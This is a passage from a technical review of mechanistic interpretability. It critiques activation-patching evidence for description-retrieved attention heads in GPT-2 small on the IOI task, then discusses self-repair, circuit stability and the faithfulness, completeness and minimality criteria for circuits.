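The top seven retrieved heads did slightly worse than seven random heads and less than a third as well as the seven reference heads. Only the set of 30 clearly beat its random counterpart.

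Chouman and colleagues warn against reading much into the 0.409, which they attribute to the retrieved set being 4.3 times as large as the reference set. Size does explain why the 30 retrieved heads restored more than the seven reference heads did. The 0.409 is only 3.5 times 0.117, so each retrieved head restored slightly less on average than each reference head. But size can't explain the gap between 0.409 and 0.233, since both sets contain 30 heads, so that gap is either real enrichment or luck.

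If it is real, the ranking behind it is odd, because a good ranking puts the most important heads first. Going from 20 retrieved heads to 30 added 0.227, more than half of the total, while going from 20 random heads to 30 added only 0.073. The gain can't be attributed to the last ten retrieved heads alone, since their effect depends on the 20 already patched. A test that stopped at 15 heads would have shown the retrieved heads to be no better than random ones.

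The three smaller values in the random column may be estimates rather than separate measurements, because they are marked as approximate and lie close to a straight line from zero to 0.233. The values in this column are also close to what one would expect if every head contributed equally. For example, 30 random heads, which are 21% of the model's 144, restored 23% of the effect.

### How much the layers explain

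The random sets match the retrieved ones in size but apparently not in layer. Chouman and colleagues' own results suggest that layer matters a lot. When they patched all 12 heads of one layer at a time, the fraction restored was highest for layers 7 (16.9%), 8 (22.3%) and 9 (29.4%). Layers 0 to 5 contributed little, and the last two layers had small or slightly negative effects.

These figures give a rough layer-matched baseline. The three layers sum to 68.6% over 36 heads, or 1.9% per head. If effects added up, seven heads drawn at random from these layers would restore about 0.13, more than the seven reference heads did, and 30 would restore about 0.57, more than the 30 retrieved heads did. The estimate is probably too high, because adding layer scores counts a signal twice when it passes from a head in layer 7 to one in layer 9. Still, someone who knew only that layers 7 to 9 matter might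 choose heads as well as the retrieval system does. If many of the 30 retrieved heads are in those layers, the layers alone could account for the ratio of 1.75 that the researchers report.

### No significant enrichment for any field

Chouman and colleagues tested each of the six fields separately for enrichment. They took the heads that each field retrieved on its own, compared their patching effect with that of random heads in a one-sided t-test, and corrected for the number of tests. The corrected p was 1.0 for every field and every retrieval strategy. They had registered their predictions before computing the GPT-2 results, and they report this failure in both the main text and an appendix.

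A corrected p of 1.0 does not prove that the heads are average, because the Bonferroni correction multiplies each p by the number of tests and caps the result at 1. With six tests, any uncorrected p above 0.17 becomes 1.0, and testing more strategies lowers that cut-off. An uncorrected p of 0.2 would not be evidence of enrichment, but it would not rule out a modest amount.

There were also only three random sets, so the counting test defined above can't give a p-value below 1/4, even if the selected heads beat all three. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random sets, or 119 after a correction for six tests. A t-test can give smaller p-values, but only by assuming a normal distribution and estimating its spread from those three sets.

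The spread across random sets could be large. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports the noising effects of single heads on the IOI task, and a few are about a third of the model's logit difference. If we use the effects of the 15 circuit heads given earlier in this report, count every other head as zero, and assume that effects add up, the fraction restored by random sets of 30 heads would have a standard deviation of about 0.27, and roughly one set in four would reach 0.409. This calculation ignores interactions and uses effects measured under a different corruption, so the true spread could well be smaller. Even so, three random sets are too few to establish that 0.409 is unusual.

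A more basic problem is that the overlap result and the null result concern different selections. The overlap result comes from the Semantics and Relations fields together. The null result comes from each field alone, and most fields alone found few of the reference heads. Out of seven, Relations found three, Descriptor and Attention two each, Semantics and Guidance one each, and Entity none. A random draw would find 1.5 on average. The Entity field contains little more than a head's number, so it is unsurprising that the heads it retrieves have no special effect on the task. Overlap and causation most need comparing for the combined selection, but the only causal result for it is a ratio of 1.75 with no p-value.

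### Other behaviours, and an image classifier

The retrieved heads did better on other behaviours of GPT-2. In four further tests, the researchers replaced heads' outputs with their averages and measured the change in behaviour:

| Behaviour | Heads ablated | Effect relative to random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying in repeated sequences, measured by loss | 3 | 3.14 times |
| Copying in repeated sequences, measured by accuracy | 3 | 2.00 times |
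| Attending to the indirect object | 10 | 4.49 times |
| Predicting common word pairs | 50 | 4.11 times |

Each ratio again relies on three random sets. The number of heads was also tuned on the same data, which tends to inflate the result. Even so, ratios of 2 to 4.5 suggest that the descriptions can pick out heads that matter for some behaviours. This is especially plausible for copying, since the descriptions include an induction score, which measures almost the same thing as the test.

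The same system passed a much clearer test on an image classifier, a small network with 224 filters (units that respond to visual patterns) that sorts pictures into ten classes, such as dog, cat and truck. To change the network's prediction from one class to another, the researchers retrieved filters associated with the target class and multiplied their activations by 30, 50 or 70. They counted an attempt as a success if the network switched to the target class and that class's probability rose by more than 0.1. They made 270 attempts, covering every ordered pair of classes at each strength.

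| Test | Retrieved filters | Random filters, same number |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: share of attempts that succeeded | 76.3% | 6.7% |
| Necessity: accuracy lost when the filters are ablated | 38.3 points | 3.6 points |

Both ratios are above 10. Three random seeds are enough when the gap is this wide, although their success rates varied here too, from 0 in 270 attempts to about 10%.

The selection probably succeeded because it used a statistic very close to the outcome. The system stores how strongly each filter responds to each class, and the test measures whether the network predicts that class. The selection rule still mattered. An early version of the system retrieved a filter for cats that responded strongly to dogs (0.92) and weakly to cats (0.31), and amplifying it sometimes strengthened the network's classification of a dog picture as a dog. Ranking filters by their response to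 the target class gave a success rate of 58.9%. Requiring the target to be the filter's strongest class raised this to 76.3%.

The sufficiency test is also weaker than it is in circuit research, where a head gets back only its normal signal. Multiplying an activation by 70 might change the answer even if the component's normal contribution is small. The necessity result doesn't have this weakness, so it is better evidence that the retrieved filters cause the behaviour.

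### Three explanations for the GPT-2 result

Chouman and colleagues offer three reasons why their heads matched the circuit without showing enrichment. They argue that the IOI circuit is distributed, so no small set of heads can restore much of the logit difference. They point out that the attention statistics they store correlate with patching scores but are not the same thing. They also say they designed the system to find heads with informative descriptions, not heads with large effects.

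The first reason, that the circuit is distributed, does not by itself explain the null result. A distributed circuit limits how much both the retrieved heads and random heads can restore, and enrichment compares the two. The seven reference heads restored only 0.117, but that was 2.3 times as much as seven random heads restored.

The second is more convincing. A head's attention pattern shows where it reads from, but not whether anything later in the model uses what it writes. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), which traces contributions through GPT-2 small without intervening, similarly notes that a component can contribute a lot and still be causally unnecessary. In the paper's check on the IOI task, for example, some first-layer components ranked highly, but they ranked just as highly on unrelated prompts. The heads known from path patching lost most of their credit on those prompts.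 Statistics from one kind of prompt can't separate the two groups. Chouman and colleagues suggest filling the Attention field with patching scores instead, which would make the selection causal but also more similar to the test.

The third reason is a fair description of the system's purpose, but it mostly restates the finding.

### Problems with the reported experiment

Several details of the experiment are unclear or inconsistent, and some of them affect what the null result means.

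The ratio of 1.75 compares the two patching results (0.409 divided by 0.233), although the main text presents it next to the recall of 0.411 as an advantage over random retrieval. The recall figures give a ratio of about 2.0 with the random baseline of 0.20 to 0.22, and 1.35 with another random baseline of 0.304, which appears in an appendix without an explanation of why it is so far above chance. The main text also describes the ratios of 2.0 to 4.5 for the other four behaviours as gains in recall, but the appendix shows that they measure changes in behaviour after ablation.

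The random patching baseline differs between the paper's two experiments. For the layer tests, the paper reports that random sets of matched size restored between −0.3% and 1.6%. A layer has 12 heads, and the random results from the other experiment imply about 9% for a set of that size. If the lower figures also applied to the retrieved sets, even the top seven retrieved heads, which restored 3.7%, would beat the baseline. The two experiments must differ in some way that the description leaves out.

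Chouman and colleagues call their corruption of the prompts "BABA". Wang and colleagues use these letters for the order of the names in a template. The usual example names Mary first and is ABBA, and naming John first makes it BABA. This swap leaves the right answer unchanged, so the clean and corrupted runs would have nearly the same logit difference, with almost no gap to restore. Keeping the opening and having Mary give the drink also produces a BABA prompt, but it reverses the answer. The label fits both changes, but the reported fractions make more sense if the corruption reversed the answer.

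The paper describes its reference set as seven "name-mover heads" in layers 7 to 9, but Wang and colleagues list only two name movers in those layers, 9.6 and 9.9. Their third is in layer 10. Layers 7 to 9 contain eight circuit heads: two name movers, two backup name movers and four S-inhibition heads. The reference set might be seven of these eight, or the three name movers plus the four S-inhibition heads. Either way, at least three of the seven are S-inhibition heads.

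This makes the 0.117 hard to understand. When Wang and colleagues gave the four S-inhibition heads the outputs they have when Mary gives the drink, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, about 95% of the way to the opposite answer. A set with three or four of these heads should have restored far more than 12% of the effect. Perhaps the 0.117 came from patching different positions, or from a different list of heads than the one described. Until that is clear, the 0.117 is weak support for the claim that the circuit is too distributed for a few heads to matter.

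Chouman and colleagues call the experiment path patching, but nothing suggests they patched anything narrower than whole heads, as in their layer test. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) uses the term in the same loose way.

The difference matters because whole-head patching is not very sensitive to name movers. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched each head of GPT-2 small, using corrupted prompts in which the other person gives the drink. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Using logit difference, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. Every head they detected was in the published circuit, but they concluded that finding the whole circuit takes path patching and much manual inspection.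 A set of name movers could therefore score no better than random heads in Chouman and colleagues' test even if it writes the answer to the logits. Patching only the direct route from each head to the logits would be a fairer test of heads retrieved for copying names.

A better comparison would take little compute. It would patch 1,000 random sets, each with as many heads per layer as the retrieved set, on the same 80 prompt pairs. That is 80,000 runs of a very small model on single sentences. This would give a p-value for the combined selection of 30 heads, which currently has none, against a baseline that already accounts for which layers the heads are in.

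## Why a few heads may carry little of the effect

Chouman and colleagues attribute their low patching scores to the IOI circuit being so distributed that no small set of heads could restore much of the logit difference. But a small set can also score low because several heads can each do the job, so that losing a few has little effect, or because the researchers picked the wrong heads. Researchers can often tell these explanations apart by scoring a series of growing sets, but not from one score for one set.

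### Effect against set size

The experiment runs in both directions. For an adding curve, start from the corrupted run, give heads their clean outputs one after another, and plot the fraction restored. For a removing curve, start from the clean run, corrupt heads one after another, and plot the fraction lost. Four hypothetical heads would give these curves:

| How the four heads work | Restored after adding 1, 2, 3, 4 | Lost after removing 1, 2, 3, 4 |
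|---|---|---|
| Each contributes a quarter | 25, 50, 75, 100% | 25, 50, 75, 100% |
| Any one is enough | 100, 100, 100, 100% | 0, 0, 0, 100% |
| The behaviour needs all four | 0, 0, 0, 100% | 100, 100, 100, 100% |
| None of them matters | 0, 0, 0, 0% | 0, 0, 0, 0% |

The second and third rows repeat the OR and AND gates with four members. Redundancy can therefore explain a low score from noising but not one from denoising.

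The IOI name movers come close to the redundant pattern. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing all three and their eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

It is hard to tell a thinly spread effect from a bad choice of heads. If 100 heads each contribute 1% of the effect, four of them restore only 4%, which looks much like no effect. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by adding heads in other orders. If they chose badly, some other order will restore the effect much faster than theirs, but if the effect is spread evenly, even the best order will barely beat a random one.

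A greedy search is a practical way to look for a better order. At each step it tries every remaining head and keeps the one that adds most. Picking 30 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads this way takes 3,885 patched runs per prompt pair, or about 311,000 for 80 pairs, which is feasible for such a small model. The search gets stuck when heads depend on one another, because no single head helps at the start. It is therefore worth also starting from the clean run and, at each step, corrupting the head whose corruption does the least damage. This leaves a small set that still works, and it can retain heads that depend on one another because they are all intact at the start.

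The curves should be averages over many prompts. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) followed a single prompt as they added connections to its circuit. With 31 connections, the circuit's output missed the full model's effect by 27%. With more connections, the error rose to about 80 times the effect. They found that such extreme values mostly come from prompts on which the full model's effect is close to zero.

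### A number for the spread

A simple formula turns a list of single-head effects into an effective number of heads:

*effective number = (sum of effects)² / (sum of squared effects)*

The participation ratio is the square of the summed effects divided by the sum of their squares. Four heads with an effect of 1 each give 4²/4 = 4. If one head has an effect of 4 and the others have none, the ratio is 16/16 = 1. Effects of 5, 1, 1 and 1 give 64/28, or about 2.3, which fits the impression that one head produces most of the effect and the others add a little.

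The formula is unreliable when some effects are negative, because negative effects cancel positive ones in the sum but not in the sum of squares. For the 15 IOI circuit heads whose noising effects appear above, it gives 1.25, as if one head produced nearly all of the effect. Using absolute values gives 8.1, which is more sensible but treats a head that opposes the right answer as if it carried part of the behaviour.

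Absolute values also make the measure sensitive to noise. Suppose one head has an effect of 1 and the other 143 have none, but measurement error gives each of those 143 an apparent effect of 0.02, positive or negative. The effective number is then 14 instead of 1. Researchers should therefore leave out heads whose effects are indistinguishable from zero, or report what the formula gives for pure noise.

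Interactions between heads cause a deeper problem, because the formula uses only single-head effects. If any one of four heads is enough to produce the behaviour, noising each head alone has zero effect, and the formula gives 0/0. If the behaviour needs all four, the formula gives 4, the same as for four independent heads. The effective number is a useful summary when the adding and removing curves roughly agree. Otherwise, it is better to show the curves.

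### Could any small set restore much of the IOI effect?

The claim that no small set of heads could restore much covers every small set. Chouman and colleagues' reference set is one of about 220 billion possible sets of seven heads in GPT-2 small. Its fraction restored was 0.117, so it does little under their intervention. That result is almost no evidence about the other sets, particularly as it is unclear exactly which heads the reference set contains.

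If the effects of individual heads simply added up, the sum of the seven largest would be the most that any seven heads could do, and 144 measurements, one per head, would settle the question. When heads interact, that sum is not a limit, and the best available evidence would be repeated failure to find a small set that does much better than random heads. The searches would include greedy adding, greedy removal and a gradient-based method, each tested on fresh prompts. Even then, the evidence would establish the claim only for one way of corrupting the prompts.

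Existing results contradict the general form of the claim. When the corrupted prompt replaces all the names, the clean output of head 9.9 alone restores roughly 70% of the gap. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) patched each head's clean output at the last position of the IOI prompt and found that the three name movers accounted for most of the positive recovery. Wang and colleagues' experiment on the four S-inhibition heads nearly reversed the answer, which is also evidence against the claim.

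Chouman and colleagues may still be right that the circuit is distributed, in the sense that many heads take part in the computation. Head 9.9 restores so much because its clean output already includes the results of earlier heads' computations. Many heads can therefore contribute to a result that then passes through a few. The IOI results support this sense of "distributed", but not the sense that no small set of heads can restore the answer.

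### Self-repair, from 2023 to now

Redundancy of this kind became a research topic when McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to teach it to cope with damage. They also found that late MLPs lower the probability of the most likely next word.

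*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* measured self-repair for individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. Without self-repair, ablating a head should lower the logit of the predicted word by exactly the head's direct contribution, so self-repair is the amount by which the actual drop falls short of that. It occurred when many of the heads in later layers were ablated, including heads in the last layer, which have no later heads or MLPs to compensate for them. The repair was imperfect and varied across heads and prompts.

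*Every Ablation Is a Dose* tested whether backup components become active when another component fails, by weakening a signal gradually instead of deleting it. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to various strengths between their normal value and the value for the opposite verdict, and measured how much later components contributed at each strength.

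A component that switches on after damage should stay level for a while and then rise. Most of the components instead changed along a straight line:

*contribution = constant + slope × strength of the signal*

The researchers tested 81 directions in the models' activations. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at new strengths fairly well. On this account, a component that always opposes the signal does so less as the signal weakens, and deleting the signal is the end of that gradual change rather than a trigger that activates a dormant component. The relationship was linear only within the normal range of activations, and the researchers chose components with an evident connection to truth or falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

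Reduced opposition may not be enough to explain repair when many heads are removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed increasing numbers of heads from GPT-2 XL and compared the output with what it would have been if no other component had responded. With ten heads removed, repair amounted to 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from other components contributing more to the right answer. With 20 or more removed, these added contributions were at least twice as large as the gain from reduced opposition. The two findings need not conflict, because a component can respond in proportion to the missing signal and still switch from opposing an answer to supporting it.

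Choosing heads is difficult because an idle backup looks like an irrelevant head. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that the two can be identical in every measurement of one component at a time in the undamaged model. The difference appears only after the main heads are removed. Ranking heads by how much their effect grew after the removal of the name movers placed a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking from the undamaged model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to 40%, so the ranking does not just pick up heads that react to any disturbance.

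The same paper also tested whether the backups cause the repair. After removing the name movers, it held the eight documented backups at their normal outputs so that they could not respond, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Holding the top eight heads from the new ranking instead lowered it by 0.90, while holding eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation.

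### Different circuits, same behaviour

If several routes can carry a behaviour, a search for one small circuit has to choose among them, and the choice may be partly arbitrary. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) shows how arbitrary it can be. The model had to continue a repeated sequence, producing D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers drew the words from four bands, ranging from rare to common in the training data, and added a control that mixed the bands. They ran the ACDC search three times for each of these five conditions, with fresh words each time, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

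Circuits for words in the same frequency band differed nearly as much as circuits for rare and common words, so the difference between rare and common words is weak evidence that the model copies them in different ways. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index of the connections was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.385 share about 56% of their connections.

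To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers took the connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. If the added connections were specialised, they should have helped mainly with the band of words that led to their selection, but they helped with the other bands 81% to 97% as much. Only about 1% of the added connections appeared in all three runs. By contrast, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters.

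The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common words, but those found with more common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. The researchers attributed this to the circuits for rarer words being larger and containing most of the others. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, the size pattern disappeared and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models, but the shared core again recovered nearly all of the accuracy.

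A null result like this is convincing only if the method could have found a real difference. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task where a cue determined which of two rules applied: copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall from the table relied on MLPs. The circuits for the two rules overlapped little (Jaccard index 0.21), and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

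### Keeping a head or keeping its connections

The same study measured how much a circuit's score depends on what "keeping" a component means. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected connections and corrupts all others. Node-level evaluation (called source-level in the paper) keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. In GPT-2 small, a first-layer head has 396 connections to the queries, keys and values of later heads. If a circuit includes one of these connections, node-level evaluation keeps all 396.

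In the largest Pythia model, keeping only the connections common to all five conditions (edge-level evaluation) gave an accuracy of about 12%. Keeping all outgoing connections of the same components raised accuracy by 85 percentage points, to about 97%. The same change added 22 points in the smallest model. An incomplete circuit can therefore look almost perfect when the evaluation restores its missing connections.

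Patching whole heads is a node-level test. It can support a claim about which heads matter, but a good score for 26 heads is not evidence for a diagram of the connections between them.

### Variation from run to run

Some of the variation between circuits arises before any search, because a connection's effect differs from prompt to prompt. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026; first version 2025) measured the exact effect of individual connections in GPT-2 small separately for each prompt pair. The standard deviation across prompts was typically about half the average effect. When the effects were estimated with EAP instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

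They then repeated the whole search on 100 datasets resampled with replacement from the original prompts. Across three tasks and three models, the circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, compared with 0.79 for freshly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. One likely reason resampling gave the lowest overlap is that a resampled dataset contains many repeats and only about 63% of the original prompts, so its averages are noisier.

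The search settings also mattered. On the IOI task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, seven versions of the method returned circuits with 3 to 12 connections, and some of these circuits had almost nothing in common. They were also poor circuits, since their output differed from the full model's on 69% to 82% of prompts. Their disagreement is therefore less troubling than disagreement among circuits that work, such as the Pythia circuits above.

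Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average Jaccard index over at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. A published list of heads could also show stability by giving the share of resamples in which each head was selected. Readers could then see which heads are selected consistently and which only just made the list.

Better scoring removes part of the noise. Wu and colleagues multiply each gradient by the change in the signal at that step, whereas EAP-IG averages the gradients. The difference matters when the signal changes mostly at one end of the path. In their tests on four models, circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as with EAP-IG, and often more.

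Wu and colleagues doubt that any scoring method can remove the effect of wording. When they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped heavily within each group and hardly at all between them. They conclude that finding one circuit for a whole task may be impossible, since people can phrase a task in endless ways. Low overlap can't justify that conclusion, since it meant little in the Pythia study. Running each template's circuit on the other templates would be a more direct test. Wu and colleagues do describe one case in which patching a circuit from another prompt to encourage plural verbs made the model favour singular ones.

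### Whether there is one circuit to find

If several circuits pass every test equally well, more data and better estimates reduce noise but do not help to choose between them. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. Suppose a behaviour takes three steps and either of two heads can perform each step. There are then eight working circuits of three heads, and each needs all three of its heads. A search will return one of the eight, so two researchers may find different circuits and both be right.

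In 2025, Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough for them to check every possible explanation. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they found that small MLPs trained on logical functions contained multiple circuits that reproduced the output without error. A single circuit could also have several valid interpretations, and the number of valid explanations grew sharply with network size.

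It is less clear how much of the variation in language models has this cause. Méloux and colleagues caution that unstable results are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it. The Pythia study distinguishes three possibilities: the search is noisy, several small subgraphs work equally well, or the model has independent routes for the same job. Its results support the first two. Showing that the model has independent routes would take targeted ablations of several circuits.

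Causal claims can still be right or wrong when a circuit is non-identifiable. Patching a given set of heads, on given prompts and with a given corruption, has a definite effect, but there may be no right answer about which list of heads is *the* circuit. In the example with eight circuits, a researcher could avoid this problem by reporting all six heads and stating which can replace which.

### Training the model to use a smaller circuit

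All of these methods take the model as it is. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, instead retrains the model so that a behaviour depends on fewer connections. The original weights stay fixed, and training changes only a small set of added weights called an adapter. Each round has four steps:

1. Rank the remaining connections with a version of EAP-IG.
2. Cut the lowest 30% by feeding them corrupted signals.
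3. Train the adapter so that the output through the remaining connections matches the original model's output.
4. Keep the cut if, on held-out data, accuracy is within 5 percentage points of the full model's and the model still predicts ordinary text nearly as well. Otherwise undo it and try a smaller cut.

Across four tasks and eight models, the resulting circuits were smaller than those from EAP-IG on the unchanged model in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The same search without retraining gave larger circuits in 29 of 32 cases, so retraining accounts for most of the reduction in size. Retraining without cutting left the effective number of connections at 0.99 of its starting value.

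Senthil Kumar tested every subset of the 19 smallest circuits, a check that is impossible for large circuits. These 19 had at most 13 connections each, and 11 of them contained no smaller circuit that worked. Connections still interacted in small circuits. In all 48 circuits tested for interactions, some pairs of connections had a joint effect that differed from the sum of their separate effects.

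For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit used 24 heads, 17 of them from the published 26. A comparable circuit in the unchanged model needed 61 heads, including 25 of the 26. The condensed circuit kept all three name movers but lost three of the eight backup name movers.

Senthil Kumar offers several pieces of evidence that such a circuit also explains the original model. The condensed circuits consist mostly of connections that already ranked highly before retraining. They gave the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test prompts. In 10 of the 11 cases he could compare, they also predicted the original model's mistakes better than equally small circuits taken from that model did.

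However, the adapter was trained to make the outputs agree, and two models can agree on outputs while computing them differently. One of Senthil Kumar's tests suggests some difference. He changed the signal that the S-inhibition heads carry in a way that should make the model choose the other name if Wang and colleagues' account is right. The answer switched in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit, but in only 64.5% in the original GPT-2. He presents this as support for the condensed circuit. It also means that the condensed circuit follows Wang and colleagues' account more closely than GPT-2 does, perhaps because retraining removed other routes that can preserve the original answer.

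The condensed circuit is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about the original model, which we can test by patching the same 24 heads with the adapter removed. It does show that the IOI task doesn't require 61 heads. GPT-2 may spread the computation over more heads only because nothing in its training discouraged it.

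## Testing a whole circuit: faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers test whether a circuit can perform a task on its own by disabling everything outside it and measuring what the remaining parts do. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. It is faithful if it performs the task as well as the full model, complete if it contains every component the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains no irrelevant components.

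This test is stricter than denoising because the circuit's heads must recompute their outputs from those of the other circuit heads (and, in the IOI study, the MLPs), without any clean outputs saved from a full run.

### The three criteria and the IOI scores

Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F(C) the average logit difference when only C is working. C \ K means the circuit without the heads in a set K. The criteria are then:

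- Faithfulness: *|F(M) − F(C)|* should be small.
- Completeness: *|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|* should be small for every set K of circuit heads.
- Minimality: for every head *v* in the circuit, there should be a set K of other circuit heads for which *|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|* is large.

Suppose that a model contains two identical chains of heads, and either is enough for the task. A circuit made of one chain is perfectly faithful but not complete. If K is that whole chain, removing K leaves the circuit empty, while the model still performs the task through the other chain. A circuit made of both chains is complete. It is also minimal, because removing a head from one chain does no harm while the other is intact, but breaks the behaviour once the other chain has been removed as K.

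The IOI circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46 out of 3.56, so it kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

The circuit's completeness is harder to judge, because its 26 heads have too many subsets to test. When Wang and colleagues used random subsets or whole groups of heads as K, the logit differences of the circuit and the model stayed close. When they built K one head at a time, each time adding the head that most widened the gap, the gap reached as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Since C \ K and M \ K differ only in the parts outside the circuit, some of those parts must matter a great deal once the heads in K are removed. The sets found this way mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not interpret them.

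In the minimality test, every head had an effect of at least 1% of the logit difference for some K. For most heads, K was the rest of the head's group, but others needed a more carefully chosen K. This standard is lenient because one suitable K is enough, and the researcher may search for it. Completeness must hold for every K, so testing a sample of K sets can disprove it but can't prove it.

A simpler circuit shows why faithfulness needs the other two criteria. Wang and colleagues made a 13-head circuit by leaving out the backup and negative name movers and some of the earlier heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so it matched the model better than the full 26-head circuit did. Tests on random subsets and whole groups of heads were enough to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete, but the greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

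Each criterion detects something that testing heads one at a time can miss. Faithfulness depends on whether the heads work together, which separate scores cannot establish when heads interact. Completeness can reveal that the circuit is missing a backup head, one that does nothing until another head is disabled. Minimality counts the backup's effect once the other head is disabled, even if patching the backup in the intact model changes nothing.

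The three criteria don't test the explanation of what the heads do, such as the claim that the model avoids whichever name occurs twice. To test this claim, Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the prompt, so that both names occur twice. The model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the rate was 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit, but the result supports their account without any intervention inside the model.

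### What replaces the missing parts

Disabling a component means replacing its output with something else, and the choice affects what the circuit has to do.

| Ablation | Replacement | What the circuit still receives |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Nothing from the ablated component |
| Mean | The component's average output over a set of prompts | Whatever is the same on all those prompts, such as the fact that a name comes next |
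| Resample | The component's output on one other prompt | The same constant information, plus details of the other prompt |

Zero is an arbitrary replacement for a component's output, and later components may rely on the average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used average outputs over prompts with three unrelated names, averaged separately for each sentence template. Resampling avoids averages that no prompt would produce, but it gives the circuit specific information that conflicts with the prompt, for example about Alice when the sentence is about Mary.

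Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) argue in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the right choice of ablation depends on what counts as part of the task. Zero ablation suits a circuit that should include the decision to output a name at all, while mean ablation suits one that only has to choose between names.

They demonstrate this with a compiled Tracr model that outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only each token's position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling this connection changes nothing, but setting it to zero breaks the model. The original ACDC study counted the connection as part of the true circuit while testing three search methods based on resampling, so the methods appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the connections needed under resampling, all three recovered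 the circuit perfectly. A low overlap with a reference set can therefore arise just because the search method and the reference set are based on different ablations.

The same researchers then varied the procedure behind the 87%:

| Change to the IOI test | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
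| Compute the mean from more prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts in the BABA order | Higher than with ABBA |
| Average the percentages instead of dividing the averages | Much higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Even the combination closest to what Wang and colleagues proposed, ablating connections at the token positions that the circuit specifies, had a median score well over 100%. As in the Pythia study, a score for whole components does not carry over to the connections between them.

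The score also varied widely between prompts. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. An average near 87% can therefore partly reflect very high scores offsetting very low ones. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. They also found that seven earlier circuit studies used seven different procedures, so their faithfulness scores are not directly comparable.

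### Why a score can exceed 100%

A circuit can outperform the model it comes from. If helpful heads add 5 to the logit difference and opposing heads subtract 1, the full model has a logit difference of 4. A circuit of only the helpful heads has a logit difference of 5, which is 125% of the model's.

The extreme values come instead from dividing by a number close to zero. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%. The separate percentages are 75% and 1,000%, which average about 540%. The second prompt dominates because the model gives the two answers nearly equal logits there, so a moderate error becomes a very large percentage.

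Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, met this problem when they looked for a circuit behind a model's answer to one particular question. A single question has no average to steady the denominator. They used the common normalised score,

*(circuit − corrupted) / (model − corrupted)*

where each term is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. Three multiple-choice questions about marketing gave these results in a small Llama model:

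| Model | Model on corrupted question | Circuit | Normalised score | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

In the second row, the model did better on the corrupted question than on the original, so the denominator is negative, and a circuit that did worse than the model scores above 1.

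The last column is Wu and Barez's replacement, normalised deviation faithfulness:

*1 − min(|model − circuit| / |model − corrupted|, 1)*

It stays between 0 and 1 and penalises overshooting as much as undershooting, but it still depends on the denominator. The first circuit missed the model's value by 0.14 and scored 0. With the third question's denominator, the same miss would have scored about 0.67. Reporting the unscaled values next to any normalised score lets readers notice such cases.

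### Testing a circuit statistically

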